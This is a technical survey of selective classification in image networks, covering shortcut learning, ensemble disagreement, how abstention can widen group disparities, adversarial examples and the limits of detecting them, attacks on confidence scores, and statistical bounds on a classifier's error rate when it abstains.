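What a network learns depends on its design and training as well as on the data. Networks tend to pick the simplest feature that separates the classes, a tendency called simplicity bias. Many image networks rely on texture, for example, and classify a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a network that detected pneumonia well at several hospitals but did badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible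 on the scan, and to combine this with how common pneumonia was there.

More data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. Most real cows stand on grass, so a larger collection of ordinary photographs will contain the same shortcut.

### The cow on the beach

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the example of a training set in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. Classifying by the animal's shape and classifying by the background fit this data equally well. But for a photograph of a cow on a beach, the shape rule gives "cow" and the background rule gives "camel".

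A network that learned only the background rule is confident whenever the background is clear. For a cow on a beach, it might answer "camel" with 99% confidence because the beach looks like the sand in the training pictures. An abstention rule based on this score would withhold the answer for a cow in a barn, where there is neither grass nor sand, but let through the wrong answer for the cow on the beach.

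Like the training photographs, the held-out photographs contain no cows on sand, so the network can be perfectly calibrated on them, and temperature scaling then has nothing to correct. Measuring the distance to the training data can also fail. If the network's features describe only the background, a photograph of a cow on a beach will have features close to those of the camel photographs.

A system can get a warning from the training data by checking whether the rules that fit the data disagree on a new input. If it gave both rules equal weight, it would put the chance of "cow" at 50%. Each rule is certain on its own, so the whole bit of entropy would count as ignorance (mutual information), and the system would abstain. The strictest policy is to answer only where all the rules that fit the data agree.

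An ensemble provides this signal only if its members learn different rules. Suppose each training run has a probability $q$ of ending with the shape rule and otherwise ends with the background rule. The chance that an ensemble of $n$ networks contains both is

$$1 - q^n - (1-q)^n.$$

With five networks, this is 94% if $q$ is 50%, but only 23% if $q$ is 5%. A bigger ensemble is more likely to include a network that uses shape, but such networks would still make up about 5% of it, so the average confidence in "camel" would stay near 95%.

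### Equally accurate networks that differ elsewhere

How much separately trained networks differ therefore has to be measured. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many networks that do equally well on held-out data. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image network, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random choices. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its rank on the pixelated ones.

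The networks also disagreed more on unfamiliar images. Two networks gave different answers on 24.5% of ordinary images from 113 classes, and on 50.9% of images from ObjectNet, which shows objects from the same classes in unusual positions and settings. This is encouraging for ensembles, but disagreement can't reveal errors that networks share, and many errors were shared. Two networks agreed on 49.1% of the ObjectNet images, but accuracy on ObjectNet was only 25.9%, so they must have given the same wrong answer on at least 23.2%. A stronger type of network, pretrained on 300 million images, had an accuracy of 52.0% and disagreed on 25.3% of the images, so pairs still shared a wrong answer on at least 22.7%, a large part of their errors.

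Underspecification can also make a confidence threshold unreliable. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease, again changing only the random seed. They compared two of the networks and found that their calibration was nearly identical on images from the four camera types used in training, but clearly different on images from a fifth. A hospital that chose a 95% threshold using the familiar cameras could get quite different error rates on the new one, depending on which network it used.

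D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where a shortcut improves accuracy on the training distribution. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous. The marks may reflect information that isn't otherwise in the image, so even the most accurate network for such images would use them. Every member of an ensemble would then probably learn the same shortcut, and a new random seed wouldn't help.

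### An experiment with coloured digits

Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, tested how shortcuts affect an ensemble's disagreement. They sorted handwritten digits into three classes (1–3, 4–6 and 7–9) and added a shortcut to the training images. In one version, they coloured the whole image red, green or blue according to its class. In the other, they coloured a single pixel in the top left corner. The shortcut was present in 50%, 95% or 100% of the 10,000 training images. They then trained ensembles of three small networks and showed them uncoloured zeros, a digit the networks had not seen.

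Without a shortcut, the networks' confidence and disagreement varied, and only a few zeros caused complete disagreement. When colour was present in 95% or 100% of the training images, disagreement was close to its maximum. Each network was almost certain of its answer, but the three chose different classes.

The single pixel had a weaker effect. At 50%, the results looked like those without a shortcut, and at 95% the networks disagreed more. When every training image had the pixel, the networks began to agree again later in training. An ensemble can therefore disagree less when a shortcut is perfect than when it is imperfect.

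The table shows the ensembles' accuracy on uncoloured images of the digits 1–9 at the end of training. Guessing would give about 33%.

| Share of training images with the shortcut | Whole image coloured | One pixel coloured |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 97% |
| 50% | 95% | 87% |
| 95% | 67% | 67% |
| 100% | 41% | 68% |

The zeros differ from the cow on the beach because they had no colour for the networks to use as a shortcut, whereas the beach contains the sand that the network associates with camels. A network that has learned only colours has no basis for classifying a white zero, so its answer may depend on its random starting weights, which could explain why the three networks disagreed. An 8 in the red of the digits 1–3 would be a closer match to the cow. Three networks that had learned only colour would probably all put it in the class 1–3 with high confidence. Wimmer and colleagues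 also say that the networks may not conflict if they all learn the same shortcut.

The study is also very small, with tiny networks and three runs per setting, and its charts cover only the least confident 20% of predictions. Ensembles of five gave similar results for colour, while the single pixel caused less disagreement. Disagreement also changed during training, so stopping at a different point could give a different signal. The safest conclusion is that disagreement depends heavily on which shortcuts the training data contain. Low disagreement doesn't show that an input is familiar, since the zeros were just as new to the networks trained without a shortcut.

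### How abstaining can widen gaps between groups

When the confidence score misses errors caused by a shortcut, those errors fall mainly on the groups for which the shortcut is wrong. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) measured this on five datasets with known shortcuts. One contains chest X-rays of patients with and without fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat the fluid with a chest tube, so a network can learn to look for tubes and other devices. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no device, who may not have been diagnosed or treated yet.

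Abstaining on the least confident answers raised average accuracy on all five datasets, but helped the worst group much less. On MultiNLI, where the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the shortcut was to rely on words such as "not". Cutting coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 points. On photographs of celebrities, where the task was to recognise blond hair and most blond people were women, accuracy in the worst group fell as the system abstained more. This group was typically blond men, who made up 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs. On the other three datasets, including the X-rays, accuracy in the worst group rose at some coverages and fell at others. Monte Carlo dropout gave similar results to the softmax score.

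Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which is the confidence of an answer, counted as positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. Confidence here is on a scale where 0 means undecided. With a threshold $\tau$, the system withholds every answer whose margin $m$ lies between $-\tau$ and $\tau$, so its accuracy is

$$\frac{P(m \ge \tau)}{P(m \ge \tau) + P(m \le -\tau)}.$$

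Suppose the margins in three groups follow bell curves with different averages, each with a standard deviation of 1. The formula then gives these results.

| Average margin | Accuracy with no abstention | Accuracy at $\tau = 1$ | Coverage at $\tau = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | 95.6% | 52.3% |
| 0.25 | 59.9% | 68.2% | 33.2% |
| −0.5 | 30.9% | 17.8% | 37.5% |

Abstaining helps the top two groups, but the gap between them grows from 24.2 to 27.4 points. The bottom group does worse because its confident answers are mostly wrong, and abstaining removes the less confident ones, which are right more often. Jones and colleagues prove that, for any symmetric distribution that satisfies a mild condition on its shape, accuracy rises with the threshold if it starts at 50% or more and falls if it starts lower. In the example, the two weaker groups also have lower coverage, so the system would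 answer their members less often and be wrong more often when it did.

The gap might widen somewhat simply because the worst group starts with more errors. To allow for this, Jones and colleagues calculated what would happen if the system gave the same total numbers of right and wrong answers but chose them at random, without regard to group. The real systems did substantially worse than this on the worst group.

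An abstention rule can therefore look successful on average while failing the people who most need it. Jones and colleagues tried to fix this by training the network to perform more equally across groups before adding abstention. They used group DRO, a training method that reduces the highest group loss instead of the average loss. The groups' margins became much more alike, and abstaining then raised accuracy in the worst group on every dataset. But the method needs a group label for each training example, so engineers have to know the shortcut in advance.

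### Training networks to disagree

Another approach is to make the members of an ensemble learn different rules, without telling them what the shortcut is. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, do this with a method called D-BAT. Engineers train one network as usual. They then train another to get the labelled pictures right while disagreeing with the first on a separate set of unlabelled pictures. For two classes, the penalty for agreeing on an unlabelled picture is

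$$-\ln\bigl(p_1(\text{cow})\,p_2(\text{camel}) + p_1(\text{camel})\,p_2(\text{cow})\bigr),$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two networks' outputs. Suppose the first network gives a cow on a beach a 99% chance of being a camel. If the new network gives "camel" 98%, the penalty is 3.5, and if it gives "cow" 98%, the penalty is 0.03. The new network can't use the background rule without paying the higher penalty, but the shape rule satisfies both demands. The two networks' average for "camel" is then about 50%, so the system would abstain.

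Pagliardini and colleagues prove that this works in a simple case with two features that predict the label equally well. The proof requires the unlabelled pictures to contain the features in new combinations, such as cows on sand. In one experiment, colour predicted the digit perfectly in training but was random in the test. An ordinary network got 12.3% right, and the better of two D-BAT networks got 90.2%.

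Lee and colleagues train one network with several output heads so that one head's answer on an unlabelled picture gives no information about another's. Requiring opposite answers would work less well, because a head that reverses another's answers still uses the same feature. They then label a few of the pictures on which the heads disagree most and keep the head that does best.

Their comparison is also good evidence that ordinary ensembles share shortcuts. In training, every waterbird was pictured over water and every landbird over land. An ensemble of two ordinary networks got only 34.8% right in the worst group. Using labelled pictures to choose the better network raised this only to 36.0%, so neither had learned much about the birds. The method with disagreeing heads reached 82.4%.

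Lee and colleagues want to find the right rule and then answer everything, so these figures don't measure abstention. But their method does something similar when it chooses pictures for a person to label, because it picks those on which the rules disagree. Pagliardini and colleagues tested uncertainty more directly by training ensembles of four networks on five classes of small photographs, then showing them pictures from other classes. Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout were often over 90% confident on these pictures, while most of the confidences from their own method, D-BAT, were below 70%. Accuracy on familiar classes was 91.2% with D-BAT and 92% with a deep ensemble.

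However, the choice of unlabelled pictures matters a great deal. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) varied how often the shortcut gave the right answer on these pictures. D-BAT did best when the shortcut was always wrong, and Lee and colleagues' method did best when it was right half the time. Away from these settings, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. When the shortcut was always right on the unlabelled pictures too, both methods did no better than guessing. Changing the type of network or its pretraining could lower accuracy by up to 20 points, and using more than two networks or heads brought no meaningful gain.

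So engineers need pictures of cows on sand before they can train a network to doubt its answers about them. The pictures don't need labels, and nobody has to know that the background is the problem, so this isn't entirely circular. But the method can't teach this doubt if the unlabelled collection has no cows on sand either. Pagliardini and colleagues also warn that if the unlabelled pictures are easy to tell apart from the training pictures, the new network can keep the shortcut for the training pictures and give different answers only on the unlabelled ones.

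*Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues, 2024) tested such methods on ImageNet with ensembles of five networks. Its own method, SED, trains the networks to disagree on difficult training images, so it needs no separate unlabelled pictures. The paper also replaced average confidence with a diversity score, which is the highest probability any network gives each class, averaged over the classes. One network that confidently disagrees with the rest can raise this score noticeably even when it barely changes the average confidence. The table compares accuracy on ordinary images with the AUROC for detecting two kinds of unusual images.

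| Method | Accuracy | Objects of new classes | Heavily corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, confidence | 85.4% | 0.909 | 0.833 |
| Ordinary ensemble, average confidence | 85.5% | 0.911 | 0.835 |
| D-BAT, diversity score | 85.2% | 0.939 | 0.850 |
| SED for new classes, diversity score | 82.9% | 0.941 | – |
| SED for corrupted images, diversity score | 1.0% | – | 0.894 |

D-BAT offers the better trade-off for abstention here, since it detects new classes almost as well as SED and is only 0.3 points less accurate than the ordinary ensemble. The version of SED that was best at detecting corrupted images was useless as a classifier, because its five members gave five different answers even on ordinary images. *A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (Spratling, 2023) warns that the usual measures for detecting unknown classes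 ignore whether the accepted inputs get the right label, so a system can score well on them while labelling at random.

The networks in Rubinstein and colleagues' ensembles shared the same pretrained layers and differed only in the last two. Sharing layers reduces the compute a large ensemble needs, but it limits how much the members can disagree. If the shared layers have discarded the cow's shape, training the last two cannot recover it. Letting the members differ in two layers instead of one raised the AUROC for new classes from 0.928 to 0.941. Engineers often build systems by adapting one large pretrained model, and an ensemble of such adaptations will also lack whatever that model failed to learn.

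## Adversarial examples and the limits of detecting them

A network that relies on a shortcut makes its mistakes by accident, such as when a cow stands on a beach. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered to cause a mistake. Abstention might still help, because the system only has to notice that something is wrong with the picture, not work out what it shows. But when the attacker can make any change up to a given size, detecting the alteration is almost as hard as classifying the altered picture correctly, though many researchers had assumed it was easier.

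### Counting failures under attack

Most experiments limit how much the attacker can change an image. Under the most common limit, $\ell_\infty$, the attacker may change every colour value by up to $\epsilon$. A limit of 8/255 allows each value to change by up to 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, which is hard to see. The $\ell_2$ limit instead restricts the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, treated as lists of numbers.

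The robust risk of a classifier $f$ is the share of inputs for which at least one change within the limit produces a wrong answer. For an input $x$ with true label $y$,

$$R_\epsilon(f) = P\bigl(f(x') \ne y \text{ for some } x' \text{ within } \epsilon \text{ of } x\bigr).$$

Robust accuracy is one minus the robust risk.

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, extends the definition to systems that can abstain. Such a system fails on an input if it doesn't classify the original correctly, or if it gives a wrong answer to some altered version:

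$$R^{\text{abstain}}_\epsilon(f) = P\bigl(f(x) \ne y, \text{ or } f(x') \text{ is a wrong answer for some } x' \text{ within } \epsilon \text{ of } x\bigr).$$

Abstaining counts as a success on an altered input but as a failure on the original, because otherwise a system that never answered would have a robust risk of zero. The definition is still lenient about abstention. If an attacker makes the hospital's system abstain on every altered scan, the robust risk doesn't rise, even though a radiologist has to read all those scans.

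### Turning abstention into classification

Suppose a system that can abstain has robust risk $\beta$ at distance $\epsilon$. Tramèr proves that it can be converted into a classifier that always answers and has robust risk at most $\beta$ at distance $\epsilon/2$.

1. Run the system on the input. If it answers, use that answer.
2. If it abstains, search all inputs within $\epsilon/2$ for one that the system does answer, and use that answer.
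3. If there is no such input, guess.

To see why this works, suppose the system succeeds on an original input $x$ at distance $\epsilon$, meaning that it classifies $x$ correctly and gives no wrong answer within $\epsilon$ of $x$. The attacker changes $x$ into $\hat{x}$, at most $\epsilon/2$ away. If the system answers $\hat{x}$, the answer is right, because $\hat{x}$ is within $\epsilon$ of $x$. If it abstains, the new classifier searches within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for an input the system does answer. The search always finds one, because $x$ is such an input. Any input it finds is at most $\epsilon/2$ from $\hat{x}$, and so at most $\epsilon$ from $x$, which means the system's answer to it is right. The new classifier can therefore fail at $\epsilon/2$ only on inputs where the system fails at $\epsilon$.

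The reverse also holds. A classifier with robust risk $\beta$ at distance $\epsilon/2$ can be turned into a system that answers only if the classifier gives the same answer everywhere within $\epsilon/2$ of the input. If the classifier is right everywhere within $\epsilon/2$ of an original input $x$, the system answers $x$ correctly. Suppose the system also answers an altered version $\hat{x}$ up to $\epsilon$ away. The midpoint between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ is within $\epsilon/2$ of both, so the classifier is right at the midpoint and gives the same answer at $\hat{x}$. The system's answer to $\hat{x}$ is therefore also right, and its robust risk at $\epsilon$ is at most $\beta$.

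Tramèr states this second result for any measure of distance, but the proof works only if there is a point halfway between the original input and the altered one. Such a point exists for images under the $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ limits. If the attacker may change a single letter of a text, no halfway point exists, and the system would never abstain.

Error-correcting codes involve the same factor of two. A sender can repeat each bit three times, so that 0 becomes 000 and 1 becomes 111. If noise flips one or two bits, the receiver gets a mixture such as 011 and knows there was an error. The receiver can try to correct it by choosing whichever of 000 and 111 is nearer, but this works only if one bit flipped. If 011 started as 000, the receiver will wrongly choose 111. In general, a code that can detect $2k$ errors can correct $k$. In Tramèr's construction, the original images correspond to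 the code words and the attacker's changes correspond to the noise.

### What published detectors implied

Tramèr imagines two defences for CIFAR-10. Defence A always answers and has 90% robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 4/255, while Defence B can abstain and has 90% robust accuracy at up to 8/255. Most specialists would have doubted the claim for A, because the highest known robust accuracy at 4/255 was about 79%, from a 2021 classifier trained without extra data. The theorem shows how to turn a defence like B into one like A, even though the claim for B sounds more modest.

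The resulting version of A would be far too slow to use, since step 2 requires a search through a vast number of images. But Tramèr thinks a slow classifier is unlikely to be much more robust than a fast one, so B would still imply something surprising. Networks seem to lack data rather than computing power, since they can reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images but not on new ones. The construction uses no extra training data, and nobody knows how to get robustness from extra computation alone. Tramèr acknowledges that this is a reason to doubt B but doesn't prove it false.

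He then applied the test to 14 published detectors. The claims for 12 of them implied a classifier more robust than any known. One detector supposedly had 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_2$ distance of 2.9, while the best classifier had 30% at half that distance. The claim for a detector that Hendrycks and Gimpel published in 2017 implied 76% on ImageNet at 5/255, where the best known figure was 30%. Some of the 12 claims exceeded the record only slightly, and the closest implied 7% where the record was 5%. But one claim about handwritten digits could not have been right, because it covered changes larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit.

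Most of these detectors looked good because their designers had tested them on a fixed set of attacks. An attacker who knows about a detector can try to fool both it and the classifier. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023) describe an early detector that used Monte Carlo dropout to reject inputs with high uncertainty. It caught 96% of adversarial CIFAR-10 images and rejected only 1% of ordinary ones. An attack designed to evade it then succeeded 98% of the time, although it needed notably larger changes to the images.

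Results for certified defences, which come with a proof of robustness to every change within the limit, fit the theorem closely. The best certified classifier in Tramèr's comparison had a robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and a certified system with abstention had 37% at 8/255. The classifier had 33% at 8/255, so the option to abstain raised robust accuracy by about four percentage points.

Robust classification is still far from solved. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compares seven training methods under the same conditions. With ordinary image augmentation, the networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 85–88% without an attack and 50–56% under attacks of size 8/255. These figures are not records. The 2021 classifier that Tramèr used had already reached 59% at 10/255, though against a weaker set of attacks.

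### What the equivalence leaves open

Under Tramèr's theorem, an efficient detector implies only an inefficient robust classifier, so detection could still take less computation than robust classification. For some artificial problems, researchers have proved that learning a robust classifier takes an impractical amount of computation, but the theorem doesn't extend those results to detectors. An efficient version might, but Tramèr considers it implausible that his approach could produce one.

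The factor of two also means that abstention could improve robust accuracy somewhat. The 2021 classifier had a robust accuracy of 85% at 2/255 and 79% at 4/255. By the reverse theorem, a system that can abstain could have 85% at 4/255, six points higher. But it would falsely abstain on any ordinary image that a change of 2/255 could make the classifier misclassify.

The theorem doesn't cover some attacks because no distance describes them. For example, an attacker might be allowed to replace one small patch of an image with anything. The proof requires two changes to add up to one change of twice the size, but two patches in opposite corners don't, because a single patch covering both corners would have to be far larger than that. The theorem also doesn't help when test inputs can be anything, though a different theory offers guarantees for that case.

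### An attacker who cannot aim

*On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) describes an attacker against whom abstention makes a much bigger difference. This attacker changes a network's features, the numbers that its last layer receives. Because a tiny change to the pixels can move these features a long way, the attacker may move them any distance, but only along a line in a random direction. The attacker knows the system, the line and the true label, and can stop at any point on the line. The theory also covers random planes and their higher-dimensional equivalents.

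A classifier that always answers can be made to err by moving an input far enough, however well separated its classes are. A ball around the data can be made so large that nearly all the data lie close to its centre by comparison. The classifier divides this ball among its classes, so at least one class, say "cat", fills no more than half of it. A random point in the ball then has at least about a 50% chance of lying outside the "cat" region. Choosing that point is the same as starting from a cat near the centre and choosing a random direction and then a distance, so in at least about half of all directions, the classifier misclassifies the cat at some distance.

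A simple rule with abstention avoids this. The system finds the training example whose features are nearest to those of the input. If the distance is below a threshold $\tau$, it gives that example's label, and otherwise it abstains. The attacker now succeeds only if the line passes within $\tau$ of an example from another class. With $m$ training examples, $n$ features and a distance of at least $r$ to any example of another class, the chance of this is at most roughly

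$$m\left(\frac{c\,\tau}{r}\right)^{n-1},$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\tau$ must be much smaller than $r$. The chance falls quickly as the number of features grows. For a single example and a threshold of one tenth of the distance, 6.4% of lines pass close enough in two dimensions, 0.5% in three and 0.04% in four. Deep networks have hundreds of features.

A smaller $\tau$ gives more protection but causes more false abstentions. Balcan and colleagues prove that false abstentions stay rare if each class forms dense clusters and there are enough training examples. They tested the rule on CIFAR-10 with 512 features and $\tau = 2$. In one version they also deleted training examples that lay within the same distance of an example from another class. The table gives each outcome as a share of all images.

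| Features and rule | Abstains on ordinary images | Wrong on ordinary images | Wrong under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned with labels, always answers | 0% | 5.6% | 100% |
| Learned with labels, nearest example | 0.0% | 5.7% | 33.4% |
| Learned with labels, nearest example after deletions | 3.3% | 4.1% | 4.8% |
| Learned without labels, always answers | 0% | 8.9% | 100% |
| Learned without labels, nearest example | 28.7% | 14.3% | 26.2% |
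| Learned without labels, nearest example after deletions | 49.9% | 2.1% | 3.1% |

With features learned from labels, the system had to withhold very few answers on ordinary images to get this protection. Features learned without labels separated the classes less clearly, so the system had to withhold half its answers on ordinary images to get a similar result.

This is consistent with Tramèr's theorem. His construction would turn the abstaining system into a classifier by searching around the altered input for one that the system classifies. Here the attacker may have moved the features any distance, so the search would have to be unlimited too. If the classifier were given the attacker's line, it could search along it and would probably find only examples of the right class. But it isn't given the line, and an unlimited search in all directions would reach examples of every class.

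Abstention therefore helps against attackers who can push an input far from anything familiar but can't choose where it ends up. If they could choose, they could give an image of a cat the features of a dog, and Balcan and colleagues accept that no rule would then help. Real attackers choose their pixel changes deliberately, so assuming a random direction probably understates their strength. The assumption may better fit changes in brightness, contrast or rotation, which Balcan and colleagues also mention.

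### The confidence score as a target

An attacker can also change a network's confidence without changing any of its answers. In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) raised the confidence of wrong answers and lowered that of right ones. They attacked EfficientNet-B0, which classified 77.7% of ImageNet photographs correctly, by changing each pixel value by at most 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, or slightly more than 1/255.

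The attack raised the network's AURC, its average selective risk over all coverages, from 0.069 to 0.553. Ranking the answers at random would have given 0.223, and the worst possible ranking, which places every error above every correct answer in confidence, would have given 0.558. After the attack, almost all of the most confident 20% of answers were wrong. This attack used full knowledge of the network. When Galil and El-Yaniv could see only the network's answers, changes of the same size raised the AURC to 0.185.

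Training a network to abstain didn't prevent the damage from adversarial examples. An attack on a SelectiveNet that answered 77.8% of CIFAR-10 images raised its error rate on those answers from 0.67% to 8.29%. These wrong answers amounted to 6.4% of all images. The network misclassified 6.5% of all images, including those it declined to answer, so it abstained on almost none of its errors.

In the hospital example, such an attack would put all 100 errors among the 800 answered scans, the worst case described earlier, and raise the selective risk from 1% to 12.5%. The hospital would see this change if it tracked errors among the answered scans, but not if it tracked only the network's accuracy over all scans. The attacker needs to know which answers are wrong, or to estimate this with another accurate network.

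Ledda and colleagues' 2023 attacks needed no labels, because they made a network more certain about any input. They mixed 600 images from CIFAR-10, the dataset the networks were trained on, with 900 from CIFAR-100, and altered only the unfamiliar CIFAR-100 images. With large enough changes, the uncertainty estimates were lower for the unfamiliar images than for the familiar ones, so an abstention rule would have withheld answers on the familiar images first. Deep ensembles were the least robust of the methods tested, and Monte Carlo dropout tended to be the most robust. Galil and El-Yaniv found that ensembles withstood their attack better than a single network, and that larger ensembles did better still. Both findings can be true, since the first study compared ensembles with dropout and the second compared them with single networks.

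Lowering confidence does a different kind of harm, because it sends people cases they didn't need to see. In *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024), this kind of attack cut a network's average confidence on CIFAR-100 from 92% to 47%, while its accuracy stayed at 88%. A combined attack, which also raised confidence in wrong answers, increased the calibration error (ECE) from 0.05 to 0.61. These attacks were also harder to detect than ordinary adversarial examples. One detector's AUC was 0.90 on ordinary attacks but only 0.54, close to chance, on those that lowered confidence. People can also manipulate the confidence that chatbots express.

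### Adversarial training with abstention

Adversarial training has the best record of any defence against adversarial examples. Engineers repeatedly alter the training images to fool the current network and train it to classify them correctly. This makes the network's answers harder to change, but it may not protect the confidence score.

Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, argue that it does. They analyse a problem with two classes, where $z$ is the true probability of one class and $\beta$ is how far an attacker can shift the network's output. The best output under adversarial training is then

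$$\alpha = z - \beta(2z - 1).$$

With $z = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the network gives 74% instead of 90%. Since it starts out less certain, an attacker must shift its output further to make it very confident. To make it completely uncertain, the attacker must move the input to the boundary between the classes, which adversarial training makes difficult. Ledda and colleagues also tested 23 adversarially trained networks and concluded that the training makes uncertainty estimates more secure.

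Galil and El-Yaniv had found that standard adversarial training gave no significant protection against their attack. They look at the ranking of inputs by confidence, whereas Ledda and colleagues look at how far an attacker can move the confidence of one input. If adversarial training also brings the confidences of different inputs closer together, smaller shifts may be enough to reverse their order.

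Stutz and colleagues adapted adversarial training to abstention in 2020. As Obadinma and colleagues describe it, their method trains a network to give altered images low confidence, so that a threshold can filter them out. An attacker who knows this will look for altered images that the network gives high confidence, so a convincing test of any such defence has to include these attacks.

EV-AT, a method that Sournac and colleagues published in July 2026, has the network output an amount of evidence for each class. Adding one to each amount and dividing by the new total gives the probabilities. With ten classes, 90 units of evidence for "cat" and none for the rest give "cat" a probability of 91%, while no evidence for any class gives each one 10%. Training pushes the evidence for an altered image towards that for the original, and the system abstains when the entropy of the probabilities is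 high.

The table compares EV-AT with standard adversarial training and with IKL-AT, one of the most robust earlier methods, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. A lower AUGRC is better. The AUROC for errors, which measures only the ranking, can be calculated from the other figures with the AUGRC formula given earlier.

| Method | Accuracy: ordinary / attacked | AUGRC: ordinary / attacked | AUROC for errors: ordinary / attacked |
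|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 85.1% / 51.6% | 0.028 / 0.123 | 0.87 / 0.98 |
| IKL-AT | 85.0% / 56.2% | 0.035 / 0.113 | 0.81 / 0.93 |
| EV-AT | 88.2% / 55.4% | 0.022 / 0.107 | 0.86 / 0.97 |

IKL-AT resisted attacks better than standard adversarial training but was worse at ranking its errors. This supports Sournac and colleagues' main point that robustness and good uncertainty estimates don't always improve together. EV-AT had the best AUGRC in both conditions.

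Oddly, all three methods ranked their errors better under attack than on ordinary images. The attack was AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks that succeeds as soon as an answer is wrong, however low its confidence. The images the network still gets right under attack also tend to be easy ones, on which it is most confident. The results therefore show how EV-AT copes with an attacker who ignores the abstention rule. EV-AT trains on images altered to distort the evidence as much as possible, so it may also resist attacks on confidence, but AutoAttack is a poor test of that.

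In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) tested their defence against attackers who know how it works. They left the classifier unchanged and trained a second network, the verifier, on images altered to fool both networks. The system abstains when the verifier gives the classifier's answer a probability below a threshold, which they set so that the system withholds about 5% of its answers on ordinary images.

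With pixel changes of up to 8/255, between 51% and 57% of the successful attacks on the classifier also got past the verifier, depending on the dataset. Between 97% and 100% got past the largest softmax output and other scores taken from the classifier itself. On CIFAR-10, the softmax output had an AUC of only 0.03 for telling altered images from ordinary ones, because the altered images nearly always had the higher confidence. The verifier's resistance depended on training it on attacks against itself. Without that training, 99.8% of attacks got through in one test. But the verifier had trained only on $\ell_\infty$ changes, and about 95% of $\ell_2$ attacks got past it on CIFAR-10 and a dataset of house numbers, though only 38% did on a third dataset.

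These figures allow a rough comparison with classifiers that always answer. The original classifier was right on 93% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Nearly every attack on it succeeded, and 57% of the successful attacks also got past the verifier, so the system's robust accuracy with abstention at 8/255 was about 40% at most. The adversarially trained networks in Sournac and colleagues' comparison reached 50–56% at the same distance without abstaining, but they were right on only 85–88% of ordinary images.

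## Guarantees when new inputs resemble the calibration data

Someone who puts a selective classifier to work might want five things from it:

1. It makes few errors among the inputs it answers.
2. It rarely abstains on ordinary inputs.
3. Both of these hold for every group of people or inputs, and not only on average.
4. They still hold when the inputs change.
5. They hold even when someone alters the inputs on purpose.

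Engineers can guarantee a low error rate without knowing how the network works, as long as new inputs come from the same source as the calibration set, a set of labelled examples kept out of training. How often the system can answer while keeping that error rate depends on the network and its confidence score. Guarantees for specific groups require much more data, and guarantees for inputs that have shifted or been manipulated usually require a known limit on how much the inputs can change.

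### Certifying one threshold

The hospital's network got 8 of its 800 answered scans wrong, an observed selective risk of 1%. Another 1,000 scans from the same source would give a slightly different figure, so the true risk could be higher than 1%.

The calculation is easiest when there are no errors. Suppose engineers fix a threshold in advance, 1,000 calibration examples reach it, and the network classifies all of them correctly. If the true selective risk were $b$, the chance of seeing no errors would be $(1-b)^{1000}$. That is 37% for a risk of 0.1%, but only 5% for a risk of 0.3%. The engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the selective risk is at most about 0.3%. The 95% refers to the random draw of calibration examples. If the true risk were higher than about 0.3%, fewer than one calibration set in 20 would produce no errors.

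With $k$ errors among $n$ answers, the upper limit at confidence $1-\delta$ is the value of $b$ that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j} b^j (1-b)^{n-j} = \delta.$$

The left side is the chance of seeing $k$ errors or fewer if the true risk is $b$. For 8 errors in 800 answers and $\delta = 5\%$, the limit is 1.8%. Statisticians call this limit the Clopper–Pearson bound.

Simpler formulas can give much looser limits. With no errors in 1,000 answers, Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit of 3.9%, 13 times the exact figure. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026), an audit of such guarantees, found that exact bounds recovered coverage lost with Hoeffding's inequality.

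### Searching for a threshold

Engineers usually want to use the calibration set to choose the threshold too, but doing so makes the calculation too optimistic. Some thresholds will have low error on that set by luck, and a search for the highest coverage tends to find them. In the audit, thresholds chosen by observed error rate alone exceeded their stated risk limit in up to 73% of trials.

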